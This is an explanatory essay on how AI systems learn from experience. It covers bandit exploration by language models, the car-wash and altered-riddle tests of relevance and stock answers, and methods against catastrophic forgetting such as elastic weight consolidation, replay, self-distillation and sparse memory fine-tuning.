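R = Σ [r(xₜ, aₜ*) − r(xₜ, aₜ)], summed over the rounds.

In round t, xₜ is the context, aₜ is the action chosen, aₜ* is the best action for that context, and r is the average reward an action earns there.

Suppose a news site can show each visitor a sports story or a political one. Morning visitors click on sport 10% of the time and on politics 6% of the time, and evening visitors do the reverse. Each wrong choice loses an average of 0.04 clicks, so 500 wrong choices add up to a regret of 20 clicks.

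If the site always shows whichever story has done better so far, it can get stuck on the worse one. About a third of the time, the first ten morning visitors to see the sports story will all ignore it. If the political story has had even one click by then, its average is higher, and the site will never show sport in the morning again. It will lose four clicks per hundred morning visitors indefinitely and never discover the mistake. A good learner must therefore sometimes explore, by trying an action that looks worse, as well as exploit what it already knows.

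A common method, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the average reward of each rarely tried action. With rewards between 0 and 1, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has tried that action. After 100 rounds, an action with an average of 0.5 over 90 tries scores 0.82, while one with an average of 0.3 over 10 tries scores 1.26. UCB1 tries the second action again because ten tries are too few to rule it out.

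An AI agent faces a similar problem when it chooses its next step. *OLIVIA* (2026) treats the user's request and the record so far as the context, and the available steps as the actions. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts only a small added component that scores the steps.

### How well language models explore

A language model's general knowledge can help a bandit algorithm. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), adding a model's guesses about rewards to the algorithm's data cut regret by 19% on a news recommendation task. This improvement required a prompt written for the task, and a generic prompt increased regret.

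Models do less well when they make the choices themselves. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work over 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Across 30 repetitions, the delegating agents usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

The names of the options can mislead a model too. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three smaller models a choice of three actions with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The labels were random strings, correct ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or swapped ranks. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means always choosing the best action and 1 means always choosing the worst.

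| Learner | Random labels | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Trusting a label at first is sensible, since an option called "Highest" usually is the highest. But each action in these trials gave the same reward every time, so Qwen and OLMo could have found the best one by trying each once, which they mostly did not do. They explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the actions' rewards were the same. Austin and colleagues think that models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training text, so they treat any positive number as a success. Such a model resembles a case-based decision maker with an aspiration level of zero.

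The most informative recent test used stronger models and real scientific data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models, including GPT-5.4, to choose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis. The task is like a bandit problem with a huge number of actions, where the result of one experiment is evidence about similar ones. The experimental results came from seven existing datasets, so nobody had to run the experiments.

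The models beat the best statistical method on two of the datasets but did worse on average. To find out how much the models' knowledge of chemistry helped, the researchers removed the chemical names from some prompts and all chemical information from others. Having the full information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the effect varied so much that the true average may have been zero, and sometimes the information made the results worse. For example, the protein name "TrpB" led GPT-5.4 to choose too many amino acids from a class that did worse than average.

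Akke and colleagues also tested whether the models gave too much weight to their prior beliefs or to new results. A rational learner cannot predict which way its own beliefs will change, because if it expected an estimate to rise, it would already have raised the estimate. The models' beliefs changed in partly predictable directions, in a pattern consistent with overreaction, and they changed most after the first results.

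The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, and mostly chose experiments that fitted their stated plans. But they chose experiments close to those already listed in the context, and a stated intention to explore had almost no relation to how new the choices were. Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. Removing the list of past experiments restored exploration, which is good evidence that the list had been limiting it.

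Keeping more of the record greatly improved scores on ARC-AGI-3. This result may differ from the chemistry study's because a model playing the ARC-AGI-3 games needs its record to avoid rediscovering fixed rules, whereas a model choosing experiments must look beyond what it has already tried. The chemistry study also used older models, and GPT-6 Astra and its successors may explore better.

An agent's records can also mislead it when the environment changes. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that old notes become "stale policy hints" when a user's preferences or a website's layout change. It argues that a test of adaptation must measure the agent's behaviour after such a change, with the weights fixed, and compare different ways of handling memory. Many studies of language-model agents do not even compare the agent with a version that has no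 memory.

### Deciding which facts matter

A bandit learner is given a ready-made description of each situation, but in ordinary life somebody has to work out what belongs in the description. An early form of this difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a program to reason about actions using logic, and found that they had to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Installing a new battery can get a car working, for example, but it doesn't change the car's colour, its owner or the day of the week. Logic alone does not supply these facts, so with 100 facts and six actions, a programmer might have to write nearly 600 statements about what stays the same.

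In AI, the frame problem was originally the problem of having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. A default rule that everything stays the same unless an action changes it removes most of this work. Philosophers have since used the term for the broader problem of how anyone picks out the few relevant facts from everything they know without checking each one, which no default rule solves.

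A question that spread online in early 2026 illustrates the broader problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The poster had tried four AI systems, and all four recommended walking. The question leaves out the relevant fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

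*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" at different distances, for a car wash and for a coffee shop. Distance should matter for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, because washing the car requires bringing it. For every model, though, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way in both cases. The models leaned more towards driving for the car wash at every distance, but six of the seven still favoured walking at 100 metres. They seem to have treated the need for the car as one consideration to add to the others, as the case-based formula also does. This method is wrong for a requirement, because no saving in fuel or time can make up for leaving the car at home.

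The models can apply the missing fact under other conditions. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that set out reasoning steps. When the same steps were part of two longer prompts written for a commercial product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

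In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 similar questions, each with an impossible plan hidden among numbers that suggest a calculation. The plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon and refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and rejected the plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight of the models did so less than 30% of the time. Models failed more often on questions that contained more numbers.

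Some models pointed out the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 still complied on 86% of the questions where it recognised the problem without first being distracted by the numbers. The models could often supply the same facts when Wu and colleagues asked about them without the misleading task, and simple changes to the prompt prevented many of the failures. The scores are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers rewrote and selected the questions to make a strong model fail. But they do show that a model can fail to act on a fact even when it knows the fact and recognises that it matters.

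### Stock answers to altered puzzles

Changing one important detail in a familiar puzzle tests whether a model can avoid applying a past lesson where it no longer holds. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet recalls that for some months ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The model gave the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, in which both weigh one kilo. Chollet argues that developers fix such prompts one at a time without fixing the general weakness.

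Many models released up to May 2025 still struggled when a familiar puzzle was changed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse than people on the variants, often repeating the standard solution.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *The Riddle Riddle*, removing the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered six riddles.

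| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People more often made the opposite mistake and took a real riddle literally.

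To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In terms of case-based decision theory, the model treats the altered riddle as very similar to the famous one because the wording matches, even though the detail that determined the old answer is gone. Burnell and colleagues list inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response, as an executive function. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles nearly word for word as Claude Opus 4.6, but it usually adapted to the altered versions, so memorising a riddle does not make the mistake inevitable.

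None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which probably made them look worse than they are in normal use. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on Humanity's First Exam, which counts only runs of 16 correct answers, rose from 74.3% at low reasoning effort to 92.4% at its highest setting. The exam covers many skills, but extra reasoning lets a model check a question's details before answering.

Models of late 2026 still give stock answers. Stock answers and accepted false premises together caused about 8% of the errors that Kelly and colleagues recorded on the exam, or less than 1% of all answers. Most of the exam's questions are not altered puzzles, so the failure rate on those that are must be higher. The share is approximate because an AI judge assigned the causes and people only spot-checked them. People can accept false premises too. When the researchers asked four people about an event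 that never happened, three named a real treaty.

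## Continual learning in a model's weights

A developer could train a model further on altered riddles to stop it from giving stock answers to them. But the same weights hold everything else the model has learned, which ordinary training does nothing to protect. The resulting damage is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have been trying to prevent it since the 1980s.

### Why new training erases old learning

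A simple example is a network with a single weight, w. Its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B, so the error is 0 on A when w is 1 and 0 on B when w is 3. Training on A sets w to 1. If training then continues on B alone, each step moves w closer to 3, because the step is calculated only from B's error. By the time B's error reaches 0, A's error has risen to (3 − 1)² = 4.

The developer could instead add a penalty for moving w away from its old value. With a penalty of (w − 1)², training minimises (w − 3)² + (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 2. With only one weight, the model can't fit both tasks exactly, and each task has an error of 1.

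With more weights, there is often a solution that suits both tasks. Suppose A's error is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂, and B's error is (w₁ + w₂ − 4)². Both weights equal 1 when training on B begins.

| Training on B | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Penalty on w₁ only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

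Without a penalty, training raises both weights equally, which damages A even though raising w₂ alone would have been enough to learn B. An equal penalty on both weights also holds back w₂, so the network doesn't learn B properly. Protecting only the weight that A uses gives the best result.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network trains on B, it minimises

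L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over the weights.

- θ stands for all the weights together, and L_B(θ) is the error on task B.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on A.
- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. It comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, which measures how steeply A's error curves upwards as the weight moves away from θᵢ*.
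- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

In the one-weight example, F is 2, the second derivative of (w − 1)². With λ = 1, the formula gives the same penalty as before, (w − 1)². In the two-weight example, F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, which gives the last row of the table. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

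The formula can be justified using probability theory. What both sets of data imply about the weights equals what B's data implies combined with what was already known after A. EWC approximates the knowledge from A as a bell curve around each weight's old value. This approximation treats the weights as independent of one another and becomes less reliable as they move further from their old values.

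Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, performance on the first task quickly collapsed. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

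They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with human-level play earning the maximum of one point per game. Without EWC, an agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below one. With EWC, it learned to play several. The agent also stored recent experience from each game and had a few weights reserved for each, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

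### Replay, separate modules and projected updates

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. In the one-weight example, training on equal numbers of examples from A and B would bring w to 2 without a penalty. The idea resembles one theory of how the brain stores memories. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that language models forget less when even 1% of the fine-tuning data is pretraining text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that combines a small amount of replay with a temporary return to larger training steps. It let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new collections of text with almost no loss on the old ones.

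Replay has also worked much better than EWC on large robot models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two of them, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on ten object-handling tasks in sequence. The table shows the average drop in success rates on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Training | Pi0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 69.6 | 75.2 |
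| New task with EWC | 60.8 | 76.6 |
| New task with replay of about 20% of old data | −0.7 | 0.4 |

Another approach is to freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. These additions, often called adapters or modules, can be very small compared with the model. Because the original weights don't change, removing the adapter restores the original model. But something has to choose the right adapter for each request, and training one adapter doesn't easily improve the others. If a developer trains a single adapter on one task after another, later training can still degrade its performance on earlier tasks.

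Projected updates remove the part of each training step that would harm an old task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store some examples from every task. Before each step, their method calculates how the weights would have to change to improve each old task. It then checks whether the planned step points against any of those directions, which it does if

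g · gₖ < 0,

where g is the gradient for the new task and gₖ is the gradient for old task k. A gradient lists how the error changes as each weight changes, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the product is negative, the method replaces the step with the nearest one that conflicts with no old task.

In the two-weight example, B's first small step raises both weights. w₁ is now slightly above 1, so lowering it would improve A. The method therefore cancels further increases in w₁ and lets w₂ rise to nearly 3. With only one weight, the method would block B almost completely, because there would be no other weight to change.

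Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested this on 20 tasks, each with digits rotated by a different angle, and showed the network each example only once. The final average accuracy was 86% with projected updates, 55% with EWC and 53% with ordinary training. A network that received all the tasks shuffled together reached 83%.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of the main approaches to continual learning in language models. The table adds the drawbacks of projected updates.

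| Method | What it stores | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples | Training on them again | None |
| Penalty, as in EWC | Old values and importance of weights | Calculating the penalty | None |
| Separate modules | New weights for each task | Little | A small delay |
| Projected updates | Old examples | A gradient for every old task at each step | None |

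Storing old examples can also raise privacy problems, and the amount of replay grows with the number of tasks. For a language model, the "old tasks" include everything it learned in pretraining, which nobody can list. To preserve an ability, a developer needs either suitable examples of it or a method that protects the model's behaviour in general.

### Backward and forward transfer

Forgetting is one kind of transfer between tasks. Backward transfer is the effect of learning new tasks on earlier ones, and forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. Let R(i, j) be a model's accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i in order, with T tasks in total. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define

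backward transfer = Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] / (T − 1), summed over i = 1 to T − 1,

forward transfer = Σ [R(i − 1, i) − bᵢ] / (T − 1), summed over i = 2 to T,

where bᵢ is the accuracy on task i of a network with random weights. Backward transfer thus compares the model's accuracy on each task at the end with its accuracy just after learning that task. Forward transfer looks at each task just before the model trains on it.

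Suppose a model learns three tasks and gets the following accuracies.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After task 1 | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| After task 2 | 80% | 92% | 60% |
| After task 3 | 70% | 88% | 94% |

By the end of training, accuracy has fallen by 20 points on task 1 and 4 points on task 2, so backward transfer is −12. Before training on each task, the network scores 5 points above the random network on task 2 and 10 points above it on task 3, so forward transfer is 7.5.

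This forward measure does not capture whether earlier training makes a later task easier to learn. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses a different measure, which replaces each term with R(i, i) minus the accuracy of a separate model trained only on task i. If separate models would have scored 88% on task 2 and 86% on task 3, forward transfer on this measure is 6. On a standard series of image tasks, the paper's method scored 6.1, while EWC scored 0.17. So a method that reduces forgetting may barely help the model learn the next task.

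Neither formula measures how quickly a model learns, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that testing more often would show this. A good backward score can also be misleading, because a model that never learns a task cannot forget it. In the robot study, Pi0 without pretraining showed no net forgetting when given plenty of replay, but it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 86% for the pretrained version.

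### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. For example, it may learn the 2,000th task less well than the first, even though the tasks are equally hard. Forgetting, by contrast, lowers its performance on old tasks.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured this loss using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made a long series of tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the final layer, which were reset. They never retested it on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not lower its score.

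The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple rules. Dohare and colleagues saw similar declines when a simulated ant had to adapt its walk to changes in friction. Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become too similar to one another. The weights had also grown large.

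Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives the least-used units new random weights. A reset unit has no effect on the output at first, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The resets kept the network able to learn. Adding only a penalty on large weights also worked on the photographs, and performance was still improving after 5,000 tasks.

These results show that networks can lose plasticity under ordinary training, but not that today's large language models do. In a related test, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models because running enough training would have cost too much. Some researchers attribute part of the effect to sudden changes between tasks, which may be more gradual in real life. The evidence on remedies is mixed. Normalisation, which keeps the signals inside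 a network within a steady range, made the problem worse in these experiments, but the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists one form of it among the techniques that help.

### Size and pretraining

In that essay, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that earlier research exaggerated both problems by using small networks. Language models go through very different stages of training, from web text to worked answers to reinforcement learning. He argues that this would not work if each stage erased most of what the model had learned in the previous one.

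*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several earlier findings that could explain the effect. Larger models may represent different tasks in more independent directions, so changing the weights for one task affects the others less. Wider networks forget less than deeper ones with the same number of weights. Pretrained models' weights tend to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to them make little difference to the error. In the one-weight example, if A's error were 0.1 × (w − 1)² instead of (w − 1)², moving w to 3 would raise it to 0.4 rather than 4.

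Developers may be able to increase this flatness deliberately. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained with a method that favours flat regions forgot less when fine-tuned to the same performance on a new task. Their pretraining error was no lower than that of ordinary models, and sometimes slightly higher, so a lower pretraining error does not by itself mean that a model will forget less.

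*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Lampinen, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. In its simplified theory, a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps those that reduce the average error most. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the training data and has three useful features, which reduce its error by 10, 4 and 1. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its error by 20. Averaged over all the data, the common task's features reduce the error by 9, 3.6 and 0.9, and the rare task's feature reduces it by 2. A network with room for two features will never keep the rare task's feature, however long it trains, but a network with room for three will.

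The network also has to retain what it learns about a rare task from one example to the next. Once a larger network has learned the common tasks well, they produce little error, so the resulting updates are weak and barely disturb anything else it has learned. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little from each appearance and lost it before the next, while larger ones kept most of it and built on it. The team then added new tasks to the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

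The robot study gives some of the clearest evidence on how pretraining affects forgetting. When only 2% of the old data was replayed, success on earlier tasks fell by about 10 to 20 points in the pretrained models and 40 to 50 points in small models trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped when all the models compared used Pi0's design, so size alone does not explain the difference. But without any replay, both pretrained models forgot heavily, as the earlier table shows.

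Evidence from fine-tuned language models is less consistent. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting*, small models fine-tuned on scientific papers lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones lost less. But Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. *CapTrack* (2026) compared many abilities across model families and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. These results may differ partly because larger models have more ability to lose, and because some researchers measure how well a model predicts its old training text while others test skills such as following instructions.

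Some of what looks like forgetting is easy to reverse. In the robot study, a few steps of retraining quickly restored skills that seemed lost. Hou and colleagues describe similar findings in language models, which keep the knowledge but no longer apply it to the old task. A low score after training therefore does not show that the weights have lost everything relevant to the task.

### When one task should speed up the next

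Lampinen thinks cumulative learning, in which tasks support one another, is a harder problem for current models than forgetting. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster (positive forward transfer), and may then understand the earlier ones better (positive backward transfer). Replay can preserve an old skill without producing either kind of transfer.

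The argument is plausible, but it rests more on a comparison with people than on measurements. Few of the studies above measured whether a large model learned its tenth task faster than its first. There are some signs of positive transfer. In one set of longer tasks, Pi0's success on earlier tasks rose by about 7 points on average as it learned later ones with replay. The change was much smaller or absent in the other sets, and GR00T showed no such benefit.

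Lampinen also cautions that continual learning may not be necessary for every goal. A model that learns a new field inefficiently may still make discoveries in it. But cumulative learning would matter a great deal to an employer who wants an assistant to become more useful over months of work. Models often learn a new task well in context, so several recent methods try to move what they learn into the weights.

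### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets seems to depend partly on how much training changes its answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers. They tested both methods on a language model with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions and choosing software tools, and on a robot model with 7 billion. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

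A small image experiment helps explain why. The network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose the network labels a picture of an even digit "4" 80% of the time and "8" the other 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both labels, so it doesn't push the network to change these proportions. Supervised training might give "8" as the answer every time, which forces a large change without improving accuracy.

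The researchers measured the change using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p₀(y) × log[p₀(y) / p(y)], summed over the possible answers y,

where p₀ is the probability of an answer before training and p is its probability afterwards. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0. If they change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, it is 0.83, using natural logarithms. Averaged over the new task, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image experiment and 71% in the language models.

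Supervised training on labels that were correct and as close as possible to the network's existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself was not essential. The researchers did not find out exactly why a change in answers on the new task predicts damage to performance on old tasks.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this finding to learn from examples without needing a reward. Their method uses two versions of the same model, a student and a teacher:

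1. The student sees a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher sees the same question together with an expert's answer. At each point in the student's text, it calculates how likely each possible next fragment is.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with the next question.

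The teacher uses in-context learning to work out what the expert's answer implies, and the student learns to do the same without seeing that answer. Because the training uses the student's own text, the student doesn't have to imitate the expert's wording. The table shows results for Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. "Old" is the average score on six tests of general ability.

| Training | Science: new / old | Tool use: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
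|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When the model learned all three skills in sequence, self-distillation also largely preserved the earlier ones, while with supervised fine-tuning the model got worse at each skill as soon as training on the next began. Some losses don't show up in the averages, however. After the science training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning.

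The method also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers based on about 200,000 tokens of articles. The model gave fully correct answers 89% of the time after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% and 80% respectively. After further training on the articles alone, it scored only 7% on these indirect questions. The self-distillation results are encouraging because models usually reuse newly trained facts poorly, but the training included a large set of questions about the same events.

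Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on good in-context learning. On the science task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. The student model sometimes picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods in learning a single task, which suggests that the main benefit of self-distillation is that it preserves old abilities.

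### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to store new facts in weights that the model uses for little else. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a language model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up a few slots that match it and combines their contents.

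To learn a new fact, the method works as follows:

1. It runs several paraphrases of the fact through the model and counts how often they use each slot.
2. It gives each slot a score that is high if these paraphrases use it often but ordinary text rarely does.
3. It trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

The score for a slot is

(share of all lookups that went to the slot) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)],

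where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and n is the number that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that gets 5% of the lookups but also appears in every reference batch scores 0.05 × log(1) = 0. It probably does something general, such as helping with grammar. A slot with only 1% of the lookups that appears in nine reference batches scores about 0.046, so the method would train that one instead.

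Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on other general knowledge questions. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, a common type of adapter, and by 11% with sparse memory. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. It forgot more when slots were chosen only by their use on the new fact, without comparing this with their use on ordinary text.

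The experiment covered facts and documents, not skills such as programming, and the model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining, and also reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In that work, the best way to choose slots depended on the task, and better protection against forgetting sometimes reduced learning.

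### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model prepares its own training material. Given a new document or a few examples, the model writes a "self-edit", which can include training texts and settings such as the size of each training step. The system fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that improve the test score, so the model learns to write useful ones more often. For a document, a self-edit might state consequences that the document only implies, which training on the document alone would not reliably teach.

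*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) ran a version of this loop on question answering with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. It defines a self-edit as potentially any procedure by which a system changes itself, including changes to the software around the model, but both studies restrict self-edits to training data and settings. The method takes a lot of computation because checking whether a self-edit works requires a round of fine-tuning and a test. The reward also depends on the task being learned, so it doesn't directly encourage the system to preserve other abilities unless the designers add them to the test.

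### Learning while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. An ordinary model refers back to its whole context for each new token, which takes more computation as a document grows. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training as it reads the document, predicting each next token and adjusting its weights, which compresses the document's content into them. Earlier training prepares the model by choosing starting weights from which it can learn quickly. With 128,000 tokens of context, the system ran 2.7 times faster than a model that refers back to the whole context, and its time per token didn't increase with context length.

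*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing open models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B. Its tests include finding facts hidden in long texts and answering 215 multiple-choice questions about documents of 33,000 to 128,000 words. The models first needed further pretraining on 100 million to 2 billion tokens of long documents.

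Both methods are mainly a different way to handle a long context. If the system discards the changed weights after the document, the next session starts from the original weights. If it keeps them and processes thousands more documents, it faces the usual problem of forgetting. Compression also loses detail, so a model may handle a contract's general content well but miss the exact date in one clause.

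Nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, would blur the division between temporary and lasting learning. It treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every new input and others change slowly, so a lesson could pass gradually from fast parts to slow ones. Lampinen suggests that AI systems may need something of this kind, because animals learn over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. But Lampinen also thinks existing methods may be enough if developers combine them, for example by having a model write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train on them.

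### Use in released models

Developers already use some of these techniques before they release a model. For example, OpenAI mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to reduce the loss of other abilities. Developers also often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence.

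Updating the weights continually for each user would be harder. A company would have to store and run a separate version of the model, or at least a separate adapter, for each customer, and training takes more computation than saving a note. Lampinen expects this to become more practical as smaller models reach the same level of performance. The updated models would also need repeated safety testing. Hou and colleagues describe a benchmark called TRACE, in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened both their general abilities and their safety behaviour. A model that passed its safety tests at release could therefore fail them after a month of learning from its users, even if none of them intended any harm.

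## Flexible memory outside the weights

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most chat platforms now save some text about the user and put it back into the context later, rather than retrain a model for each user. Suppose a user mentions in March that their sister Ana is allergic to nuts. In May, the user adds that tests have narrowed the allergy to walnuts. In June, the user asks what to bake for Saturday, having said a week earlier that Ana is coming to dinner that day.

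To suggest a good cake, the assistant needs a flexible memory. It must store the allergy after a single mention. It must recall it from an indirect cue, because the June question mentions neither Ana nor allergies, and use it for a purpose nobody had in mind in March. It must also replace "nuts" with "walnuts" in its memory, or it will needlessly rule out an almond cake.

### Kinds of memory

Psychologists divide human memory into several kinds, and AI researchers have borrowed the names.

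| Kind | What it holds in a person | Nearest part of an AI system | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | What someone is thinking about now | The context | The June question |
| Episodic memory | Particular events | Saved conversations | What the user said in March |
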